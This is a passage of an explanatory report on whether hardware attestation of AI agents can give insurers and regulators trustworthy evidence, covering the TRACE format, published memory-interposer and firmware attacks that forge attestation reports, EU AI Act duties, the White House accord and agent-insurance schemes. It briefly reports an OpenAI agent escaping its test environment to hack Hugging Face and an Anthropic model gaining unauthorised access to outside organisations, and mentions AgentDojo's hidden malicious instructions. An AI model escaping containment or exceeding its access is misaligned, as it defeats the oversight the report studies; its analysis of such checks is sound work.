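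The format is still useful to the insurer. If the gateway runs in enforcing mode on genuine hardware, the record is good evidence that the gateway applied the approved rule to every call that reached it.

### OPAQUE and the case for a common format

OPAQUE sells confidential computing software. On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE and that the foundation would provide neutral governance. It named AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi, as joint developers. The institute's announcement, TII (2026), lists AMD, Intel, OPAQUE and the institute itself as founding collaborators and Microsoft as a supporter.

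Both announcements named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine later corrected its report, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), because the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements. The correction doesn't explain the removal or name a replacement host.

The Linux Foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE in ten weeks. That shows some interest, but not how many companies use TRACE, because automated systems often download the same package many times. The count also doesn't show whether any insurer accepts TRACE records.

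Supporters argue that a shared format would let companies keep the same evidence when they change cloud or hardware, and let outsiders check it without a vendor's own tools. This would help small insurers most, since they can't afford to build a verifier for every product. A shared format could also make policyholders easier to compare. If every policyholder's evidence lists the policy hash and enforcement mode in the same place, an insurer can quickly find the companies whose gateways are only in advisory mode.

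OPAQUE also sells infrastructure that produces this kind of evidence. AMD's *From Risk to Resilience* (2026) describes OPAQUE's commercial platform, which runs on AMD's protected hardware and adds policy enforcement and audit functions. This is a concern because making a format a condition of insurance would increase demand for such platforms.

Siddique describes a business model in which anyone could generate the evidence with free software, while a commercial authority would vouch for it at scale, much as certificate authorities do for websites. Siddique acknowledges that this would restore some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid, and that formats tend to change to suit their largest implementer.

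The other supporters also have commercial interests. AMD and Intel sell the processors. In Intel Capital's *OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B at $300M Valuation*, the institute's chief executive describes the institute as both an investor in OPAQUE and a partner. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OPAQUE and TII Launch Open Standard for Verifiable AI Governance* reports that OPAQUE had acquired technology the institute developed.

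These interests matter more for what the format contains than for whether a record is true, since a signature check works the same way whoever designed the format. The sample has fields for the processor, the policy and the data class, which a confidential computing platform can readily fill in, but it has no field for the person who approved a payment, which the insurer in the invoice case would want most.

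Neutral governance should make it easier for insurers and regulators to ask for such a field, if they take part. An insurer can already limit its dependence on OPAQUE by requiring the original hardware evidence with each TRACE record and choosing a verifier that neither OPAQUE nor the policyholder runs.

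## Attacks on the hardware and other ways the trust can fail

A shared format makes hardware evidence easier to read but no harder to forge. The difficulty of forging it depends largely on who has access to the machine. Chip makers designed server TEEs mainly for customers who rent a machine but don't want to trust the cloud company running it. That company controls the system software, but it guards its buildings and usually gains nothing by lying about one customer's program. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the threat models for confidential computing, which define the attacks its designers set out to stop, have always excluded physical attacks.

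An insurer has to consider a different adversary, the invoice company itself. The company may own its server, keep it in its own building and work on it undisturbed for as long as it likes. It also has a motive to forge a report, because if the approval check was off when the 48,000 euros were sent, the insurer's decision to pay the claim could depend on that report.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch in blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation. These networks use the chips to avoid trusting the operator, but the chip makers rely on the operator for physical security. If the invoice company instead rents its server from a large cloud provider, its staff can't open the machine or replace the hypervisor, and the original threat model fits much better.

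### Physical attacks on server memory

A TEE's data leaves the processor whenever software stores it in the server's memory modules. The processor encrypts the data first, but server chips use weaker encryption than Intel's earlier design for PCs. That design protected only 512 megabytes, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte. On these server chips, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The processor also can't detect when the memory returns an old copy of the data.

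Most of the published attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The attacker usually also needs control of the system software, which an operator already has. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are the previous and current generations of server memory.

| Attack | Products | Access and equipment cost | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Altered memory module, $10 | Opens protected memory, so the software may no longer match its measurement |
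| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Brief access, about $50 | Exposes SGX attestation keys and opens protected memory on AMD |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access, under $1,000 | Yields an SGX attestation key, which can sign false reports |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access, under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX reports |
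| DDRop, 2026 | Intel TDX and server SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Brief access, $159 in parts | Forged TDX reports |

BadRAM makes a memory module report twice its real capacity, which gives an attacker a second route to protected data. SecurityWeek puts the cost of the attack at $10. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers worked on both BadRAM and Battering RAM. The Battering RAM interposer gets past such fixes because it behaves normally while the server starts, so a check at start-up can't rule it out. It "turns malicious" later, at the flip of a switch, according to the researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025).

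WireTap and TEE.fail recover attestation keys just by observing memory traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that WireTap's researchers did this on a machine "in fully trusted status". Chuang and colleagues then extended the work to DDR5 and TDX. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives the attack time as three minutes, and the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15. According to that post, a forged TDX quote with nonsensical measurements passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a test network and on a non-production copy of a blockchain service.

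The invoice company wouldn't need a TEE if it had a stolen attestation key. It could run an altered agent on an ordinary server and sign a false report that the approved runtime was in a protected area. A nonce wouldn't expose the fraud, because the company could sign a new report for every challenge. Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a GPU in another computer, while their own workload ran unprotected. The link between CPU and GPU evidence relies on measured software on the CPU, so it fails once somebody can forge the CPU's report. On AMD hardware, they extracted an application's signing key from a protected virtual machine, which is a serious leak, but not of AMD's attestation key.

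*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), disclosed in September 2026, describes the attack that comes closest to the insurer's problem. The researchers made a server's memory silently ignore updates, so the processor kept using old data. On TDX, they could start a virtual machine containing any software and replace its recorded launch measurement with that of an approved virtual machine. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. The attack requires neither a stolen key nor a victim, since the attacker runs their own virtual machine, as the invoice company would.

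The forgery worked even in TDX's stronger memory protection mode. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that two other results, reading a victim's memory and switching a victim's machine into debug mode, worked only in the default mode. The $159 covers parts at a build quantity of ten, but not research or assembly. But the team has released its designs and code, so anyone repeating the attack can skip most of the research.

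### Forgery with software alone

Several attacks on AMD processors in 2026 didn't require opening the server. Fabricked interferes with how the processor routes memory traffic at start-up. Tom's Hardware reports that it works every time and can forge attestation reports. *Mior* (September 2026) describes another attack that forges reports by targeting the same routing system. *SKYFALL* describes a third attack, which lets privileged software read data from protected virtual machines. If that data included an agent's instance key, the attacker could answer as the agent.

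Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, went after the secret from which AMD chips derive their attestation keys. AMD designed this derivation so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer keys. The chip hashes a root secret repeatedly and gives the firmware only the result. Leaving out some further steps, firmware with version number v gets

seed(v) = the root secret, hashed 255 − v times

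The chip gives version 12 a value it has hashed 243 times and version 10 a value it has hashed 245 times. Version 12 can calculate version 10's value by hashing its own twice more, but version 10 can't reverse the hashes to get version 12's. Anyone with the root secret can calculate every version's value.

Shen and Qin extracted that root secret from EPYC Milan, AMD's first server generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including versions the server had never run, so requiring recent firmware doesn't protect an insurer against this attack. The simplest response is to reject reports from that generation, at least when the operator controls the server.

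The researchers reported the extraction on 8 April 2026. AMD replied three weeks later that no action seemed necessary, because the attack begins with a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. That reply is weak, because AMD introduced versioned keys to stop old vulnerabilities from compromising reports about newer firmware.

### How the chip makers responded

Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as outside what their products promise. In its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) wrote that its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against a physical attacker. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Intel extended this position to newer processors in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD declined to provide fixes for the Battering RAM attack (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025)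 or the TEE.fail attack (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Neither company announced any key revocation in these statements.

Intel recommended a stronger memory mode on its newer processors to defend against attacks like Battering RAM, but DDRop later forged measurements in TDX's version of that mode. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that software updates cannot change the encryption engine, so a full repair requires new chips.

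AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists firmware updates for four series of server processors against an attack that needs physical access, although AMD considers that attack out of scope too. The update for Milan did not change one of the version numbers in attestation reports, so a verifier that checks only that number can't tell an updated server from one without the update. AMD lists a separate status bit next to each server update, presumably so that verifiers can check for the fix.

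The makers' openly stated position is reasonable for a customer of a well-guarded data centre. But an insurer that accepts a report from the invoice company's own server room is relying on a protection that neither Intel nor AMD offers. Intel tells relying parties to find out how well a platform is physically protected.

### Proving where a machine is housed

The chips can't resist an attacker who opens the server, so several proposals try to prove that the server is somewhere the attacker can't go. Sakurai, who proposed one of these schemes, TEE Anchor, compares the main ones, which differ most in who vouches for the machine.

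| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Drawback for an insurer |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's loaded key (VLEK) | A cloud provider registered with AMD | Works only on AMD chips |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Works only on Intel chips, and the owner may be the company under scrutiny |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages the machine | That organisation may be the company under scrutiny |
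| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud provider, through a TPM | Inherits any flaw in the TPM |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance registry | Several independent organisations | Registration is slow and costly |

Data Center Execution Assurance, which *Proof of Cloud* (2025) introduced, also adds 300 to 550 milliseconds per TPM quote, far more than TEE Anchor does. The difference hardly matters for a payment that a manager has spent minutes approving.

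The insurer cares more about independence than speed, so a certificate that the invoice company signs for its own server is of little use. A cloud provider's certificate is better evidence. The Proof of Cloud Alliance can provide stronger evidence still, because its members can witness a machine's location in person, fit tamper-evident radio beacons, and vote on each addition to a shared, append-only registry.

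A company that insists on keeping its server could put it in a tamper-evident enclosure. The seal helps only if someone independent fits it, records it and inspects it later. DDRop's interposer takes minutes to install, so an inspector should also look inside the server before sealing it. Even then, tampering is discovered only at the next inspection. An inspector who finds a broken seal in December knows that someone may have opened the server since the last inspection, but can't tell whether this happened before a payment in March.

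Housing the server securely reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by the authorities. An invoice company would need an accomplice for the first two, which makes fraud more expensive and more likely to be discovered. Evidence from outside the server also limits fraud, because a company that forges its own report still can't forge the bank's signed reply or remove a payment from the bank's records.

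### Stolen keys and late revocations

A verifier accepts whatever a trusted key has signed, so an attacker may find it easier to steal a key from the organisation that holds it than to attack the chip. How much the attacker can forge depends on which key they steal.

| Stolen key | What the thief could forge |
|---|---|
| One chip's attestation key | Reports that seem to come from that chip |
| A chip maker's certificate-signing key | Certificates for chips that don't exist |
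| A verifier's signing key | Favourable verdicts on any machine, without any evidence |

Sakurai notes that the chip maker knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. An AMD service manages the seeds for the keys that cloud providers load onto AMD chips. An insider who stole the seeds from such a service could imitate many chips without physical access to any of them. A maker could also certify the wrong key by mistake, and the certificate would pass the same checks as a correct one.

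The insurer can limit the damage by recording the identifiers of the invoice company's chips at the start of the contract and rejecting all others. The company could then no longer use a key from someone else's server, but it could still use one it had extracted from its own.

When a key is stolen, the issuer normally revokes it by publishing a notice that verifiers should no longer accept it. Somebody has to discover the theft first, and the servers in the WireTap and TEE.fail experiments still had full trusted status after the researchers had taken their keys. The maker then has to confirm the report and update its list. Sakurai expects that to take time, so TEE Anchor lets the organisation that manages a machine revoke its own certificate at once. Checking this second revocation list added less than a millisecond. However, a dishonest operator wouldn't revoke its own certificate.

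Coordinated disclosure adds to the delay. Researchers normally tell the maker about a flaw privately and wait before publishing, which gives honest users time to update. Shen and Qin reported the first part of their attack on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 12 May, 126 days later. AMD's August 2026 bulletin lists several updates, the first of which AMD had released nine months earlier. Until a flaw is made public, an insurer has no public reason to demand the update, but anyone who has found the flaw independently can exploit it.

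Revocation becomes impractical when a flaw affects nearly every chip. Chuang and colleagues say that TEE.fail affects nearly all commercially available server TEEs. Revoking all their keys would cut off every honest customer, and replacement keys in the same chips would be just as easy to extract. The absence of a revocation therefore doesn't prove to an insurer that a chip is sound.

### A verifier that the operator pays

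The company that runs the agent may choose and pay for the verifier, for example as part of a subscription to an agent platform. The verifier then has a commercial reason to keep that company satisfied. It could favour the company without signing a false statement by accepting firmware with known flaws, using the company's own hash as the reference value for the policy file, or leaving the detailed findings out of its result. In each case, the insurer would still receive a validly signed "affirming" verdict.

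An honest verifier can make similar errors, like the missing nonce comparison that Sokolov found in Veraison's example for TPMs.

The safest arrangement is for the insurer to run the verifier, or to choose and pay one. If it accepts a verifier that the company pays, the contract should give it the appraisal policy and the original evidence so that it can repeat some of the checks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 verdicts are too lenient. If the insurer re-examines 100 at random, it has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰). It couldn't find any from the signed verdicts alone.

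Rechecking by a second verifier detects a careless or biased appraisal, but it doesn't detect a report forged with a stolen key, because both verifiers trust the same chip maker.

### Dependence on a few chip makers

Most of the evidence in the invoice case ultimately depends on a certificate from Intel, AMD, NVIDIA or Amazon. These companies decide which firmware counts as current, which attacks are in scope and when to revoke a key. An insurer that disagrees with them can reject a product but can't repair it or inspect most of it.

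Shen and Qin found no public documentation of how AMD protects its root secret, and they describe the security processor as a proprietary black box. They had to reverse-engineer the protection before they could find the flaw in it. AMD published part of the processor's firmware in 2023, and another researcher then found several flaws in it, including typing errors and missing input checks. More openness would probably help defenders, though attackers can read published firmware too.

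Requiring evidence from two vendors, as Apple does for its servers in Google's data centres, protects against a mistake that only one of them has made, but less against a weakness they share. TEE.fail and DDRop affected both Intel and AMD because their memory encryption has the same two gaps. Identical data produces recognisable repeated values, which TEE.fail exploits, and the processor can't detect outdated data, which DDRop exploits. A forged Intel report was also enough to make NVIDIA's evidence misleading.

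For some regulators it also matters that all four makers are American. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, 2026), a report on the diversion of attested connections, calls trust in the hardware manufacturer the core issue and notes that Europe's plans for a sovereign cloud rely on confidential computing. A European regulator that insists on a European data centre and verifier can still depend on an American company's key.

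### Signatures that have to last for years

The insurer checks a live report within seconds, but a dispute over the 48,000 euros could reach a court years later. By then, someone may have extracted the chip's key or broken the signature algorithm. Either would let a forger create a report dated 2026, and the court could not tell it from a genuine one by the signature alone.

A timestamp from a public log solves much of this problem, because a forger in 2032 can't add a new report to the log's 2026 entries. The log's own signatures also become less secure over time, so the archive has to renew them. Suppose the insurer gets a new timestamp with a stronger algorithm in 2029, and somebody breaks the old algorithm in 2032. A court in 2034 can rely on the 2029 timestamp because it shows that the report existed before anyone could forge it that way. Waiting until 2033 to renew would be too late,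 because somebody could have forged the report after the break in 2032.

The insurer also has to keep everything a later expert would need to repeat the check: the certificates, the revocation lists as they stood that day, the reference values, the appraisal policy and its own record of the nonce. If a maker revokes a chip's key in 2028 because of a theft in 2027, a report with a 2026 timestamp can still be good evidence. Without the timestamp, the insurer can't show that the report is older than the theft.

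A large quantum computer could break the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that most systems use today, including those made with AMD's attestation keys. The US standards institute NIST has published post-quantum algorithms, which rest on different mathematics. Moving attestation to them may take longer than moving a website, because the factory fixes part of a chip's start-up code and some older chips may never be able to use the new algorithms. The insurer can protect its archive before chip makers switch by having each report timestamped with a post-quantum signature on arrival. The timestamp fixes the report's date, but a report from a compromised chip could still be false.

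The move to post-quantum cryptography became more urgent on 2 December 2026, when eight companies backed the US government's call to speed it up (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026). They included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run large clouds, but not the chip makers Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. The chip makers' absence doesn't show how far they have got with their own plans.

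Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

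The statement names no algorithms and does not mention attestation, so it is not evidence either way about whether attestation keys are safe. An insurer can reasonably ask its verifier and the chip makers which signature algorithms they use and when they plan to replace them, but the announcement is not grounds for rejecting today's reports.

New algorithms can also prove weak. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no production system. A contract that requires reports to remain checkable for ten years should allow more than one change of algorithm and specify who pays for renewing the archive.

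## What regulators and insurers ask for and could do with attestations

An archive of checkable reports is useful only if a regulator or insurer will act on it. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the reported terms of the White House accord of September 2026 call for hardware attestation of agents. It is less clear whether any insurer relies on it, because insurers rarely publish how they assess applicants.

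### Logging, cybersecurity and oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in a 2026 amending regulation, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. An agent that only pays supplier invoices is probably not high-risk, but Annex III would cover an agent that screens job applicants.

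Three of the duties are close to what attestation can support. One is the logging duty in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, which requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, but the article doesn't require a signature or proof of which software wrote the entries.

The cybersecurity duty in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system. A company that switches off its own approval check is not one, so the duty protects the operator against outsiders, much as the chip makers' products do. The invoice company's insurer, however, is worried about the operator itself.

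The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If Article 26 applied to the invoice agent and the dispute over the 48,000 euros began in the seventh month, the company might lawfully have deleted the log. An insurer that wants the log kept longer has to require that in the contract.

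Oversight is the hardest of these duties to capture in a file that hardware can measure. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that an organisational chart is not enough evidence of oversight. It lists better evidence: a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the events that trigger an intervention, an escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Attestation could strengthen the last item by showing that approved software wrote the record, but the other items are facts about people and procedures.

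The amending regulation also lets a company that lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the new dates keep supplying that type and model without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. A dated series of attestation results could show a regulator that the software had stayed the same. If the software had changed, the results couldn't show whether the change was significant, because a security patch alters the hash just as a new model does.

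Attestation could still enter the law through technical standards. A high-risk system that conforms to an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty, so companies have a strong reason to follow one. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were in development. If a later standard on logging or cybersecurity accepted hardware evidence, many companies would probably adopt it without any change to the Act.

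### What the AI Office has asked for

The EU's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their duties already apply, and the Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later. The Office expected providers to have prepared their documentation and either signed the EU's code of practice or complied in another way.

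Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes a more targeted use of these powers. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the report, adds that the office requested information because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

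By 6 December the office was still assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

A regulator that finds a company's own documents insufficient has an obvious use for evidence the company couldn't have written. In this case, though, attestation would have answered only some of the regulator's questions. Hardware could have shown which network rules a test environment had loaded when an agent got out, but investigators would still have had to find out why those rules failed.

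### Outside auditors under the White House accord

In the United States, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically summarized part of the terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies at the White House meeting as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

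The companies have since committed to setting minimum standards for oversight by 31 January 2027 and to hiring an external auditor to verify the safety of their models. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports these commitments from a White House statement.

The accord does not bind businesses that only use these companies' models, so it would not affect the invoice company directly, but it could help the company's insurer. Suppose an auditor examines a model and the provider later changes the weights. Customers who rent the model can't tell whether the audit still applies. If the auditor recorded the hash of the weights, and the provider served the model from attested hardware, the insurer could check that the model reading invoices was the one audited. It would be sensible to include this in the January standards.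 They should also cover who pays the auditor, since this raises the same doubts as having the operator pay the verifier.

### The Appia Foundation

Laws and international standards tend to state aims in general terms, but assessors need something more specific to test. The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June, is meant to provide this through public specifications in two layers. One layer will contain requirements and guidance, and the other will help assessors apply them, with testing criteria and a classification of components. Members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard, Siemens and Armilla AI, which works on insurance for AI.

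Appia's most relevant idea is that evidence should pass down the supply chain. A model provider shows once that its model meets the relevant specifications, and its customers reuse the result instead of having the model assessed again. The invoice company could then limit its own assessment to its system prompt, policy file and approval procedure.

This works only if each customer is using the assessed version. The launch announcement does not mention hardware attestation, but a measured hash would link the version in use to the assessed one more reliably than a version name would.

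### What insurers ask for

Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, says in the announcement that AI systems become more insurable when people can assess them against credible, shared criteria. The best-known attempt to write such criteria for agents is AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. This start-up launched in 2025 and ties insurance to certification. To get a certificate, a company has its agent tested and its controls audited in areas including security, reliability and privacy. The certificate is evidence about the agent that the auditors examined, and attestation could show whether the company is still running that agent between audits.

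Other insurers have moved to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion, worded to apply to almost any use of AI, for several kinds of management and professional liability cover.

If the invoice company's insurance policy excludes AI agents, proof that an agent ordered the 48,000-euro payment could defeat the claim, so the company has a reason to lose the record or present the payment as an employee's work. A policy that covers agents gives the company a reason to prove that its agent followed the approved rule, so an insurer that wants honest evidence about agents has to offer some cover for them.

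Insurers have long relied on signed questionnaires to assess security controls. Travelers' 2022 case against the manufacturer International Control Services, over a disputed statement about login security, shows the limits of this approach. The signed statement helped Travelers get out of the contract, but it did not prevent the ransomware attack, and the manufacturer was left without cover for it.

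An insurer may need attestation less than its supporters suppose if it can void a policy whenever it discovers a wrong answer on the application, because the applicant then bears much of the cost. But the insurer has to discover the error and perhaps prove it in court, and companies that gave wrong answers but have no losses go on paying too little. Policyholders have at least as much to gain from attestation. A company that discovers only during a claim that its approval check is off may have no insurance. Attestation could reveal the problem earlier, while the company can still switch the check back on.

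### Pricing the cover

Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies that run invoice agents. These figures are invented. A company with a working approval check has an expected loss of 40,000 euros a year, and a company without one has an expected loss of 100,000. If 30% of the companies lack the check and the insurer can't tell which, the average cost is

0.7 × 40,000 + 0.3 × 100,000 = 58,000

The insurer has to charge everyone at least that, plus its expenses. Now it offers a separate price to companies that attest the check. Attestation is imperfect, and in 10% of the attested companies the check doesn't work, perhaps because the rule has a gap or a payment route bypasses it. The attested group costs

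0.9 × 40,000 + 0.1 × 100,000 = 46,000

An attested company could therefore pay 12,000 euros less than before. Each additional percentage point of failures adds 600 euros, so if 30% of the attested checks failed, the group would cost 58,000 euros and the discount would disappear.

The companies that don't attest pay for this discount. Suppose 50 companies attest, and 45 of them have a working check. Of the 50 that don't attest, 25 then have a working check and 25 don't.

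| Group | Working check | No working check | Average expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 | 30 | 58,000 |
| Attested | 45 | 5 | 46,000 |
| Not attested | 25 | 25 | 70,000 |

The total expected loss is 5.8 million euros with or without attestation, because sorting the companies only moves the cost between them. Losses fall when a company installs a check to avoid the higher price, and each company that does so saves 60,000 euros a year. The 25 well-run companies without the right hardware pay 70,000 euros to cover an expected loss of 40,000.

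The 10% is the hardest number to obtain. An insurer can't derive it from a valid signature and, without a history of claims from attested agents, would be guessing. The insurer could start with a small discount and adjust it as claims arrive.

Averages also hide the risk of many losses at once. If 50 policyholders run the same guardrail, one flaw can produce 50 claims in the same week. The recorded hashes let the insurer count how many policyholders share a component before it sells more cover, though attestation doesn't remove the risk.

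### Checking a condition during cover

A questionnaire describes the company on the day somebody signs it. An insurer could instead make the approval check a condition of coverage and verify it throughout the year. The contract would have to name the accepted measurements and policy file, require that the guardrail block forbidden payments instead of only logging them, and set a maximum age for the evidence.

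The contract also has to specify what happens when a check fails. Suppose the insurer checks every hour and one check in a thousand fails for an innocent reason, such as an update that arrived before its reference value. Each company would fail about nine times a year, and an insurer with 1,000 policyholders would see 24 such failures a day. If every failure suspended cover, the cover would be quite unreliable, so the contract should allow time for repair and provide a person to contact.

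Britain's Insurance Act 2015 offers a model for handling breaches. Under the Act, breaking a promise known as a warranty generally suspends cover while the breach lasts and no longer voids the whole policy. Attestation suits this approach because it can help show when a breach began and ended.

However, hourly checks don't show exactly when an approval rule stopped being active. If the 15:00 check passes, the 16:00 check fails and a payment leaves at 15:40, those two results don't show whether the rule was active at the time of the payment. Producing evidence for each payment would avoid this problem, and is probably a better choice than checking the server around the clock for a company that makes a few hundred payments a month.

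A regulator could use similar checks. The amending regulation describes powers for the AI Office to request information and inspect premises when it supervises AI systems directly. A remote check with a fresh nonce would be cheaper than a visit and could happen without warning, though an on-site inspector can also look for a second, unattested server.

### Settling a claim

When the invoice company claims for the 48,000 euros, the evidence can narrow the dispute but won't always end it.

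| What the evidence shows | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| The approved rule ran, and a manager's key approved this payment | The company met the condition; the parties may still argue about whether the policy covers a fraud that a manager approved |
| The approved rule ran and allowed the payment because of a gap | The company met the condition; the insurer had accepted the rule |
| The guardrail was only logging violations | The company breached the condition |
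| No evidence covers the payment | The contract has to decide who bears the uncertainty |

The company holds most of the records and would gain if an unfavourable one disappeared, so missing evidence should normally count against it. An exception for documented outages would be fair, especially if the bank's records support the company's version of events.

Under the same British act, if a company gave a wrong answer that was neither deliberate nor reckless, and the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, the insurer may reduce the payout to the share of the correct premium that the company paid. If premiums equal the expected losses in the pricing example, a company that paid 40,000 euros instead of 100,000 would recover 40% of its loss, or 19,200 euros. Dated evidence that the check was working when the company signed the form would help show that it had answered honestly.

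### Verifiable agent insurance

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes automating insurance payouts. The proposal responds to the weak position of customers whose agents cause harm. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions, and a customer claiming against a provider may depend on logs held by that provider.

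Suppose the invoice company bought its agent from a vendor. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The vendor registers a promise, such as "no payment above 10,000 euros without approval", in a form that a program can check. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, stores hashes of the rule and its settings and holds the vendor's deposit.
2. Before each tool call, the vendor's recording software signs a description of the call and sends it to the customer. The call goes ahead only after the customer's software has stored that message. Afterwards, the recorder signs the result, with a hash that links it to the earlier records.
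3. A customer who finds a violation files a claim and puts down a smaller deposit, which discourages baseless claims.
4. The vendor has three days to give the full record to an independent verifier, who compares it with the signed hashes and runs the rule.
5. If the agent broke the promise, the customer receives a fixed payout and gets the deposit back. Otherwise, the vendor receives the customer's deposit.

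If the vendor sends nothing, or sends a record that doesn't match the hashes, the customer wins by default. This gives the vendor a strong reason to preserve the record, but it also means a payout doesn't prove that the agent broke the promise.

The second step closes a gap in ordinary logs. If the recorder signed only completed calls, the vendor could let the agent make a payment and never sign the record. In this design, the customer already holds a signed announcement of the payment. Recording added less than 80 milliseconds to each tool call and cost under one US cent per session. Hua and colleagues also tested 16 claims on a live blockchain.

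They then measured how often such promises catch violations in three existing benchmarks. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in the data that an agent reads. τ³-bench simulates airline and retail customer service, and ClawsBench simulates office work. On the last two, the researchers also had the agents produce fuller structured records, such as what the user had authorised.

| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Caught with the original records | Caught with fuller records |
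|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | Not retested |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) |

The headline figure of 79.8% is the share of violating runs in which the system caught at least one violation, so a run with three violations counts as a success even if the system catches only one. The figure doesn't measure the share of violations caught or the share of claims the scheme would settle correctly. It also depends on the mix of benchmarks, because AgentDojo supplies 60% of the runs and the researchers carried over its original result.

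Some of the promises would be harder to write in practice. One AgentDojo promise forbade messages containing a specific phishing link, which a vendor wouldn't normally know in advance. For the other two benchmarks, a majority vote of three language models determined which runs contained violations. The results matched human reviewers' judgments in 27 of 30 sampled runs on τ³-bench and 24 of 30 on ClawsBench.

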